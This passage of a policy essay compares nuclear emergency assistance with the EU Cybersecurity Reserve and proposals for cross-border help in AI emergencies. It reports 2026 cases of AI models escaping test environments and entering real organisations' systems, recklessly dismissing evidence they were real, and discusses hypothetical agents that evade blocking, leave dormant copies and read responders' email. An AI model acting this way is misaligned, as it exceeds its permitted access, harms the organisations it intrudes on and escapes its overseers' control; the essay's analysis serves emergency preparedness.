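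Requests are probably few mainly because the need for foreign help is rare. Few of the 3,242 recorded events can have needed a foreign team, since the list includes earthquakes and unconfirmed suspicions. But the published totals cannot rule out that reluctance to ask for help could matter a great deal in the few serious accidents, where a handful of missing requests would be enough to leave patients without proper treatment.

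To find out, researchers would need a record of each serious event that shows how many people were severely injured, whether suitable treatment was available in the country, the dates when officials recognised the accident and asked for help, and whether the state accepted any offer of help from the IAEA or anyone else. The state's reason for declining an offer would be especially useful.

Suppose 40 accidents in a decade caused severe radiation injuries. If 20 of the affected states had suitable hospitals and the other 20 all obtained foreign help within a week, the low number of missions would be no cause for concern. But if ten of the 20 states without suitable hospitals had turned down help, or had never told the agency about the patients, reluctance would be a serious problem.

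The IAEA must already hold part of this record, since it knows which states it offered help to and how they replied. It could publish yearly totals of requests, offers accepted and offers declined without naming anyone, which would avoid the confidentiality rules that keep most mission reports private. Governments rate the severity of some events on a public international scale, and submitted 22 ratings through the agency's secure website in the year to June 2025. Researchers could compare the most severe of these events with the list of missions. To find accidents that governments never reported, researchers would have to look for patients in the records of the few hospitals that treat severe radiation burns.

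## How states help one another after cyberattacks and AI incidents

The nearest equivalent to RANET for digital emergencies is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which lets public authorities call in private security firms that the EU has hired in advance. Unlike the Assistance Convention, it has a deadline for answering requests and a budget for the help. Governments have nothing comparable for AI. They run institutes that test AI models, and some require companies to report serious incidents, but none of these arrangements is known to provide for sending experts to another country.

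### Who can call on the Reserve

The Cyber Solidarity Act, an EU law in force since February 2025, created the Reserve. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the text of the act, lists the users as the member states' cyber authorities, the team that protects the EU's institutions, and the cyber authorities of some non-EU countries that take part in the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund. A hospital whose computers have failed cannot apply directly but must go through its national authority, much as a private company must to join RANET.

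Only significant or large-scale incidents qualify, and the affected organisation must belong to a critical sector, such as energy, health or transport, or be an EU institution. A user must take all appropriate measures of its own before it can receive support, so the request has to describe what the authorities have already done, along with the likely impact, the help needed and any other support available.

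The European Commission has entrusted the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) with running the Reserve. The procedure is much simpler for member states than for other countries.

| Step | EU member state | Associated non-EU country |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | None | Decision by the Council, where the member states' governments vote, valid for up to a year |
| Who assesses the request | ENISA | European Commission |
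| Time limit for the reply | 48 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If two requests rank equally | Takes priority | Comes second |

The 48-hour deadline applies to the reply, and help may arrive later. The firms must be able to start "within a short timeframe", which the law does not define. Even so, a member state that is refused can look elsewhere within two days.

When requests compete, ENISA and the Commission compare the severity of the incidents, the importance of the organisations affected and the risk that the incidents will spread to other countries. A non-EU country could therefore lose out in an attack that hits the whole region.

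The law also requires the Commission to evaluate the Reserve by February 2027, including how long it takes on average to answer requests and to deploy help. The IAEA publishes no such averages for RANET.

### Firms hired in advance

RANET depends on governments' own teams, while the Reserve contracts companies to provide services. Each company must show that it has relevant experience, suitable staff and secure systems, and can work in the languages the user needs. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the agency also checks who owns each company. The law allows exceptions for EU-based firms under foreign control if European-controlled firms lack the necessary expertise and the security risk is proportionate.

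The EU pays the firms through the Digital Europe Programme, which provides €36 million over three years, according to ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?*. That averages €12 million a year for 27 member states, the EU's institutions and a few neighbours. A member state that needs help therefore does not have to find the money first, as Peru had to when it needed a hospital for the injured worker from Chilca. The law lets the Commission and ENISA donate or resell the services to non-EU countries.

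Paying firms to be available could waste money in a quiet year, so the contracts let ENISA convert unused hours into preparedness work, such as exercises or tests of a hospital's cyber defences. This suits security specialists because they can use the same skills before and after an attack, though a similar rule would be hard to apply to a burns unit.

Member states can also use EU grants to help one another directly. In justified cases, a grant can cover costs incurred before the application, so a government can send its experts first and apply later.

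The rules on damage protect the helper less than Article 10 of the Assistance Convention does. Each contract must state who is liable, and the law frees the Commission, ENISA and the user from contractual liability for damage to third parties. If a technician repairing a hospital's network accidentally wiped the records of a clinic next door, the clinic would probably have to claim against the technician's firm. The firm therefore has a reason to be careful, and probably to charge for the risk.

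A member state must report the results and lessons to the Commission, ENISA and the EU-wide networks of national cyber authorities within two months of the support ending. These reports should spread lessons more widely among governments than RANET's confidential reports do, though not to the public. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* that in May 2026 ENISA would not disclose details of the services or their users.

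### How much it has done

ENISA helped respond to four incidents in 2025, three under an older support programme and one under the Reserve, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). The IAEA sends about one mission a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a security firm can do much of its work remotely. Users gave the incident support a perfect satisfaction score, but there were too few cases for the score to mean much.

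ENISA delivered 145 services under the two schemes in 2025. Of these, 129 were preparedness services, mainly tests of organisations' defences, and the other 16 were retainers, which keep a firm on call.

The Reserve became fully operational only at the beginning of 2026. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that the EU's main cyber exercise then included the first test of the procedure for activating it. The scenario involved attacks on ports and railways.

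Staffing may be a weakness. ENISA has only four permanent posts for this work and relies mostly on temporary staff, whose contracts end with the funding agreement. The agency reports that this causes high turnover and makes it hard to recruit senior people.

### Moldova's elections in 2024 and 2025

Moldova, a candidate for EU membership, has used two European schemes in successive elections. For the first round of its presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU, both held in October 2024, its government IT and cybersecurity service asked for help from the EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams, which consist of experts from participating member states rather than private firms. Belgium, the Netherlands, Croatia, Romania, Poland, Austria, Latvia and Lithuania sent people to the capital, Chișinău, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence.

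These teams belong to Permanent Structured Cooperation, an EU framework for joint defence projects. They resemble RANET's joint assistance teams more closely than the Reserve does, because governments lend their own specialists. L24, a Lithuanian news site, reported that in Moldova they examined government equipment, tried to break into official systems to find weaknesses, and monitored cybersecurity during the vote. The mission was the largest the teams had yet sent to Moldova, and its members worked in two groups with different tasks. It is unclear how the eight governments divided the cost.

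Moldova sought help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve before its parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. The Council had authorised support on 14 July (Council of the EU, *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458*, 2025). But the Commission did not announce its agreement for ENISA to run the Reserve until 26 August, less than five weeks before the vote (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025).

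ENISA decided that its normal purchasing rules and checks on firms' ownership would take too long, so it used an exceptional procedure to hire help for Moldova and Ukraine. It cited the election as one reason for the urgency. The scheme was designed around contracts signed in advance, but it began with an emergency purchase. This should matter less now that ENISA has contracts in place, though it shows that a legal right to request help is of little use until someone has arranged the supply.

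Pup writes in *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova’s 2025 Elections* that the Reserve's support for Moldova was its first deployment outside the EU. It was probably also the only Reserve case in ENISA's figures for 2025. Pup describes the deployment as a team of experts sent abroad, but ENISA has not disclosed how many people took part, what they cost or whether they all travelled.

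The EU also helped Moldova by sending its first hybrid rapid response team, which deals with threats that combine methods such as disinformation and cyberattacks, according to Sharipzhan (2025), in *EU Monitoring Threats To Moldova's Elections Amid Alleged Russian Plot*. Radio Moldova's *Cyber defense over influence* reports that Romania's cybersecurity agency protected government systems and the voting arrangements for Moldovans abroad. It also quotes Romania's president calling the work of his country's intelligence services "decisive".

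Because so many parties helped, the outcome does not show how much the Reserve contributed. On election day, a large attack forced the authorities to block a web-hosting platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline, but the vote went ahead. The Romanian president's praise for his country's services is weak evidence that Romania's help mattered most, although a neighbour that speaks the same language and already knows the systems has obvious advantages.

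### Permission before the emergency

Moldova gets permission to use the Reserve one year at a time. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed another year, starting on 15 July, after checking again that Moldova had prepared for attacks, was complying with its agreement with the EU and remained a suitable partner for EU policy. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) notes that helping a non-EU country can affect the EU's relations with others.

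Ukraine waited longer for access because its parliament first had to ratify an agreement with the EU, which it did in the spring of 2026, according to ForUA's *Україна отримала доступ до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС для захисту від масштабних атак* (2026). The Commission proposed support on 18 May, and Ukraine could use the Reserve by 15 June, as the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) reports. Four weeks is quick for a decision by 27 governments but far too slow if an attack has already shut down a power grid, so the procedure works only for countries that complete it before an attack.

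The Assistance Convention has no such political test, but the Reserve gives its smaller group of countries a much firmer promise of help.

Outside Europe, governments mostly rely on direct help from an ally. The United States sent FBI specialists to Montenegro after attacks on its government in August 2022. In March 2023 it announced $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's cybersecurity, about 11 months after a criminal group began ransomware attacks on the country's ministries. The money could help Costa Rica rebuild its systems, but it came too late to help during the emergency.

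In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed an EU protocol that would let any member state call all 27 governments together after sabotage, a cyberattack or a drone incursion (Martin, 2026, *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*). The protocol would help governments agree on a response, but it would not itself supply technicians.

### What exists for AI

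Several countries have government institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, formed an international network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare test methods and run joint tests. The network has no known procedure for one institute to send staff to another country in an emergency, and no known register of experts like RANET's.

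Some AI companies must report serious incidents to public authorities. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

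Under both laws, an authority is told when something has gone wrong, but neither law creates a team to deal with it. Their definitions also leave gaps. For example, California's law covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, so an AI model that broke into a company's computers without hurting anybody might not be covered.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A working channel could save hours if one government needed to ask whether a dangerous system was running on the other's territory. It would serve part of the purpose for these two countries that the Convention's permanent contact points serve for more than 120. Neither government appears to have published terms for lending experts.

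| Arrangement | What it provides | Does it send or lend experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Shared methods and joint tests | No known provision |
| EU and Californian reporting duties | Reports from companies to an authority | No |
| US–China channel | Contact between two governments | No published provision |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Security firms under contract | Yes, if the AI incident is also a serious cyber incident |

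The Reserve may be the most useful of these in practice. EU law defines a cyber incident by its effect on data and services, regardless of who caused it, so an intrusion by an AI model could qualify as readily as one by a criminal. A firm from the Reserve could help a hospital fix the security gap and restore its records. But it would have no right to shut down the model or inspect it, and after the intrusions of 2026 most of the essential knowledge was to be found in the model.

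### Who knew about the 2026 intrusions

On 21 July 2026 the American AI company OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Its competitor Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

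The models were supposed to attack fictional targets. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it, had noticed the mistake, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed to a misunderstanding between them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
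|---|---|
| January | A Claude model enters outside systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the three intrusions in Anthropic's first report |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three intrusions |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and tries to reach the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its findings |
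| August | It discovers the January intrusion |
| September | It publishes the fourth case and a longer analysis |

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published. Neither had detected the intrusion, so neither could have asked its government for help, and its government could not have asked anyone else. Recognition took about three months for the earliest case in the first report and about seven months for the January case. Once Anthropic knew of the first three cases, it took three days to send the warnings. As at Goiânia and in Panama, recognition took far longer than the next step.

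The affected organisations could see what had happened on their own computers, if they knew to look. Anthropic had records of what its models had done and of their written reasoning. It could also stop the tests, and did so on the first day of its search. A foreign team helping one of the organisations could have changed passwords and looked for damage, but without Anthropic's records it would have struggled to find out where the intruder came from or whether it might return.

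Others could sometimes limit the harm without this knowledge. One model published harmful software on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it. The site's automatic security checks removed the software after about an hour, weeks before Anthropic warned the site's operators.

Anthropic had the records, but its first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, missed the January case. In a wider search of about 481 million records, software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. That search found no further cases of similar severity. Few outside teams could carry out a search on that scale in an emergency, even with permission.

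Anthropic also changed its explanation of the intrusions. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers reached this conclusion by rerunning models from points in the original tests, changing the evidence they were shown and studying their internal workings, which requires access to the models as well as to the records.

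Anthropic was investigating its own failure, so its account needs an outside check. The company agreed to an investigation of at least eight weeks by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR may examine records from outside the period of the intrusions and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. This access resembles the "unfettered access" that the RANET manual requires for visiting teams, but METR has it under a private contract that Anthropic chose to sign.

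The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in that database, covers the intrusions between April and July. Its AI-generated summary could help researchers count such events, but it appeared after the company had made them public.

None of these intrusions was an AI emergency, since the companies involved could deal with them, and no state is known to have asked another for help. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute, a government body, had run the test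 itself, it did not have to wait for a company to tell it what had happened.

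## What the nuclear record implies for help in an AI emergency

An AI emergency is serious harm, or an immediate threat of it, that an AI system causes and that no state or company can handle alone. No state is known to have asked another for help with one. The nuclear record suggests that agreeing on contact points, costs and claims beforehand would help. But nuclear missions often take days to arrive and depend mainly on experts whom governments can send, while an AI emergency might spread in hours and need the staff of a private company.

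### Proposals for lending experts

The proposal closest to RANET is in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. Allied governments would create rapid-response teams of technical experts who would work across borders to diagnose a threat and keep it from escalating. The international network of government AI institutes would host the teams, because its members already run joint tests and have agreements with leading AI companies. States with less capacity could rely on regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities.

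The same paper recommends drafting treaties now and keeping them ready for a crisis. As a precedent, it cites a US-led draft amendment on refrigerant gases that was ready years before governments agreed on it in 2016. Negotiators would fix the scope and main obligations early but could leave burden-sharing until later. That would make drafting easier, but the nuclear record shows the risk of postponing decisions about money. After the accident at Chilca, the doctors advised transferring the patient to France, but the search for funding delayed the transfer.

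In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby proposes putting the United Nations in charge. Every country would name a contact point that answers day and night, and a global coordinator would convene governments and experts. The best argument for this plan is that it would give technical help to countries without advanced AI capacity, many of which belong to no alliance that would send them a team. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that bodies working by consensus are probably too slow for an emergency.

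The two proposals are compatible. A UN office could pass on requests, as the IAEA does, and allied governments could supply most of the teams. In the nuclear system, only a third of the Assistance Convention's parties have registered capabilities in RANET, but any IAEA member can ask for help.

In a separate article on superintelligent AI, Truby calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment, according to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. A single channel could prevent contradictory instructions, but governments would have no authorised alternative if it failed. In 1987, Brazil received help both through the IAEA and directly from other governments.

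Other writers have borrowed more from the nuclear treaty on warning than from the one on assistance. Truby cites nuclear accident treaties for their rapid notification, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also refers to the Early Notification Convention. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that "reporting is not response". One finding in its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, an AI conference, is that the capacity to respond to AI incidents "exists on paper only" (The Future Society, 2026).

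### The case against the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover early control of the technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic regulation, so emergency assistance is not a main theme. Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about the risks.

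The differences could matter even more in an emergency. The strontium sources in the Georgian forest stayed where the woodcutters left them, and doctors already knew what radiation does to skin. An AI agent, however, might copy itself to another country or change its methods when somebody tries to stop it. Experience with one model might also be of little use with the next.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, understanding why is still useful. A more specific reply is that the Assistance Convention has mostly dealt with hospital machines and industrial sources. These resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do, because private organisations own many of them and they can harm people for weeks before anyone identifies the cause.

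This reply is convincing on how help is organised, such as who may ask for it and who pays. It is much weaker on the technical work, because no nuclear mission has had to deal with a source that resisted recovery.

### Does a request need a threshold?

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. States can ask for help without such a threshold. Under the Assistance Convention, Peru could ask for help with one injured worker, and any other state could refuse. States need a threshold when they promise in advance to send experts, release money or allow action on their networks.

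Truby would define an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. The definition includes events in which governments only suspect that AI is involved, which is sensible because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage. The cross-border requirement makes less sense for requests for help, since a country could need foreign help with an AI agent that had damaged only its own hospitals.

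*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Some events trigger an international response before anyone has confirmed harm, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a developer's loss of control. When the team applied the criteria to ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for an alert (which can include practical support), and three for no international response.

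One of the two alerts concerned an autonomous agent that had pursued a misaligned strategy. A system that offered help only at the highest level would have excluded that case. Gomez and colleagues also criticise a threshold in California's AI law of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from a failing ambulance service might be far below that threshold when outside help could do the most good.

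Severity scales have a similar problem. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish degrees of loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the warning signs on five levels. At the highest level, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. Governments could use such a scale to decide when to spend large sums, but a state that waited until level five to ask for advice would be asking too late.

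### Registering teams when companies have the experts

Panama and Georgia received foreign specialists before any state had applied to join the IAEA's first network, so a few doctors can be found without a register. A register is more useful when the skills are unusual, as with the reactor engineers Japan needed in 2011, many of whom worked for private companies.

AI emergencies would make governments even more dependent on companies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Current and former officials and policy analysts had to respond to a fictional cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and turned out to have been carried out by uncontrolled AI agents. Many participants noted that most AI talent was in the private sector and the government might need to partner with AI companies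 to analyse the agents quickly.

Companies do not hold all the evidence. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems. Government institutes also have their own testers, who could check a company's explanation of what its model had done.

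An AI register should therefore list company teams as well as government ones, and governments should have contracts with the companies, as the EU does for its Cybersecurity Reserve. Each entry should state which models a team can inspect or shut down, much as RANET entries name reactor types. Entries would need to be checked more often than RANET's two-year cycle, because a team's knowledge could be out of date within months.

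Models whose weights anyone can download need separate entries. Their developers cannot switch off other people's copies, and someone may have altered the copy that is causing harm. Companies that host the servers, or independent specialists who know the model, might be more useful than the original developer.

### Help only on request

The strongest argument for waiting for a request is that a government under attack cannot easily tell an uninvited rescuer from another intruder. The government also knows which systems its hospitals most need.

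But requests can come late. Peru waited 69 days after the accident at Ventanilla to ask for help, and two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered in 2026 could not have asked because they had not noticed the intrusion. Consent is also harder to obtain when an AI agent causes harm in one country from servers in another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that stopping such an agent would require either coordination or a violation of another state's sovereignty.

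Gruetzemacher also warns that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. For an accidental loss of control, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. A system that deliberately resists would call for a planned series of stronger measures that officials authorise. Circuit-breakers could save hours, but a false alarm might cut off a hospital, and an attacker might trigger them on purpose.

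A reasonable compromise would require a request before foreign experts enter a state's networks, but not before they send a warning or offer help. Early offers may shorten the delay, as they seem to have done in Peru. A developer should also be free to stop its own model without waiting for a foreign government to ask. States could consent in advance to a few limited steps, such as blocking listed internet addresses for six hours.

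### When the likeliest helper is a rival

In RAND's exercise, the participants' response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they would have prepared for a military confrontation. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, but the scenario did not confirm the cause until a week after the attack.

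ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. In early October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was proposing a procedure for the two countries to notify each other if something went wrong with AI (The News International, *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, 2026).

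The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging, since the Soviet Union and the United States both sent help to Brazil during the Cold War. But treating patients from the Goiânia accident revealed little about either country's weapons. According to Hatz, Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

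Rivals could therefore start with help that exposes little. One government could send the other the addresses an agent was using, or confirm that a company had shut down an account, without giving anyone access to a model. For more intrusive work, a state could ask a third country that both sides accept to do it. The IAEA has played a similar role at Zaporizhzhia, where it negotiates with Russia and Ukraine over repairs to power lines.

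### Who would pay?

Patients in the known cases often received free or donor-funded treatment abroad, but somebody had to find the donor first. Remote help in an AI emergency would avoid most travel costs, but few countries could pay at short notice for a search as large as the one Anthropic made after the 2026 intrusions.

The developer best able to help may also have caused the emergency. Billing the victim would then seem unfair. But if joining the response committed the developer to paying for everything, it might hesitate to admit that its model was involved.

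A standing fund could avoid this argument by paying for the first 72 hours of work, then recovering the money from whoever was responsible. The Cybersecurity Reserve's modest budget suggests governments could start such a fund without spending much, although one large emergency might exhaust it. In quiet years, the fund could pay for exercises in countries that lack their own experts.

### Immunity and compensation

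Many states have opted out of the Assistance Convention's rules on immunities or claims, but no state is known to have refused to send help for that reason. Companies might be more cautious. An AI company deciding whether to work on a foreign hospital's computers could fear liability, much as American firms did in the early years of nuclear power.

The Convention's rules would also leave larger gaps in an AI emergency than in a nuclear one. Article 10 covers harm in the requesting state's territory, but switching off a rented server in that state might disrupt a clinic in another country. Article 8 protects experts from prosecution only in the requesting state. If they entered a server elsewhere without its owner's permission, they might be committing a crime under local law.

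Legal protection for helpers also has drawbacks. A rule that encourages experts to volunteer could leave a clinic that lost its records without compensation. A developer might also try to use its role in the response to escape responsibility for releasing a dangerous model.

A standing agreement could protect experts who act in good faith and within written instructions, wherever the damage occurs. This protection should not cover the harm that led to the request, so that joining the response does not excuse the original fault. The agreement could require the fund to compensate outsiders such as the clinic first, then recover the money from anyone who was grossly negligent. This would be better for victims than the Convention, which lets a state opt out of both immunity and compensation, leaving victims to sue a foreign expert.

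### Trade secrets and security weaknesses

The confidentiality of RANET's mission reports may encourage requests, but it also slows learning. An AI response team would need to see material that is even more sensitive, such as a company's model weights, a government's passwords, and security flaws that attackers could still use.

Secrecy could do more harm in an AI emergency than in a nuclear one because the same flaw may exist in thousands of networks. If one country's experts discover how an AI agent gets into hospital computers, hospitals in other countries need to know that day. But publishing every detail at once would help other attackers, so security researchers often tell the software's maker first and publish after it has had time to prepare a fix.

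A similar rule could separate technical warnings from the rest of the case. The team would immediately send other governments' contact points the signs of an intrusion, without naming the victim, and keep trade secrets in a restricted report. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend anonymous or combined reporting where competition discourages companies from sharing information. A public account could follow after 90 days unless the affected state gave a specific reason to withhold part of it.

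States would also need to promise not to keep a newly discovered flaw for their own intelligence agencies, which would be hard to check. A cautious government might let foreign experts examine copies of selected records but not give them direct access to its network.

### Signing a plan before anyone acts

It took two days to agree on the plan for moving the Chilca patient to France. A delay like that is often tolerable in a nuclear mission, but in a fast AI emergency the attack might last less than two days.

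RANET requires a signed Assistance Action Plan for anything beyond information and simple advice, even when nobody travels. The same rule would probably cover most useful AI help, since experts would need to read records and test the model. Copying it unchanged would delay remote help, which could otherwise arrive fastest.

Current reporting deadlines would not solve this problem either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers up to two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes. Developers can report sooner, but a government that learned of the cause on the second day would have little time left to negotiate.

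There is still good reason to sign an agreement before help begins. A technician with control of a country's networks could accidentally cause a wider failure than the one they came to fix, and officials need to know who authorised each step. States could sign the general terms in advance and, during the emergency, add only a page listing the systems, the permitted actions, the person in charge and when permission expires.

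Remote work also needs a safe connection. If the AI agent can read the government's email, it may learn the response plan. Truby recommends authenticated analogue methods such as radio for crisis messages, and RAND's participants wanted secure communications and backup systems. These measures would also help after an ordinary cyberattack.

### A request to stop an AI agent

In a hypothetical example, country A has no leading AI company. At 08:00 on a Monday, its ambulance dispatch and benefit payment systems begin to fail. Its engineers suspect criminals and reset the passwords, but the failures return. At 20:00 they realise that the intruder is an AI agent that tries a new method each time they block it. The agent uses a model from a company in country B and runs on rented servers in country C.

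A decides to seek foreign help, and the table follows RANET's eight steps from that moment. The hours are invented too, so the table is useful only for showing where time is lost.

| RANET step | Hours without standing agreements | Hours with them | What the countries could settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 10 | 1 | Which official may ask, and how much they may spend |
| Check of the request | 2 | 1 | A common form and tested contact points |
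| First assessment | 6 | 2 | Which records foreign experts may read |
| Alert to possible helpers | 2 | 1 | A register that includes companies |
| Offers | 12 | 2 | Cost and liability terms for company staff |
| Choice of offers | 4 | 1 | Whose experts A would accept, and for which systems |
| Action plan | 24 | 2 | General terms and export permission |
| Activation | 6 | 2 | Secure connections and vetted staff |
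| Total | 66 | 12 | |

The experts start work at 08:00 on Tuesday if standing agreements are in place, and at 14:00 on Thursday if they are not. The offers and the action plan take 36 of the 66 hours in the slower case, because the company's lawyers want protection from claims and three governments have to approve the terms.

An agreement on cost would let the company begin without first finding out whether A could pay. Its staff would know from the liability terms what they could safely do, including on servers in C. Both could be ready years before an emergency, although companies as well as governments would have to sign them.

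Data access needs more detail. A's ambulance records contain patients' names and addresses, and A's privacy law may prevent it from sending these abroad. A could prepare a version without personal details, or let B's experts inspect the records on a computer that stays in A. It would also need to decide who could approve an exception if the personal details turned out to be important.

Export controls could delay help in the other direction. B might require a licence before the company shared a restricted analysis tool, and under some countries' laws even showing technical information to a foreign official can count as an export. B could issue a standing licence for named emergency teams, though it would probably want to exclude model weights. A would rarely need the weights if the company could examine the model itself.

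The standing agreements do not shorten the 12 hours A took to recognise the agent, which in the faster case is half of the 24 hours between the first failure and the start of foreign help. A warning from the company could have saved more time than a better action plan, if the company had noticed how its model was being used.

If the agent depends on the company's computers to run the model, the company could cut off the agent's account within minutes, and should not need to wait for all eight steps. But if the agent has its own copy of the weights, the company has nothing to cut off, and the owners of the servers in C would have to act. C therefore needs to be part of the standing agreement even though its public services are working normally.

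Stopping the agent would not make it safe to reconnect everything. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices that could restart once the authorities relaxed their controls. A's engineers would have to check for them before restoring its networks, so foreign experts might stay involved for weeks.

If B were A's rival, A might suspect B of sending the agent and refuse to let B's experts near the ambulance system. A could still ask B to shut down the account and share the agent's known addresses, while experts from a third country examined the network. A standing agreement could specify this limited help, but it could not ensure that A trusted the information B sent.

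The agent might also attack B. Governments that had promised to send experts would then need them at home. Some officials feared that neighbouring countries would have the same problem after a large nuclear accident. In RAND's scenario, similar attacks occurred around the world. A standing agreement should therefore include a rule for which requests come first, perhaps giving priority to systems that lives depend on.

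A digital fix could relieve some of this pressure. A burns surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, but B's experts could send the same fix to every affected country, if each had engineers who could test and install it.
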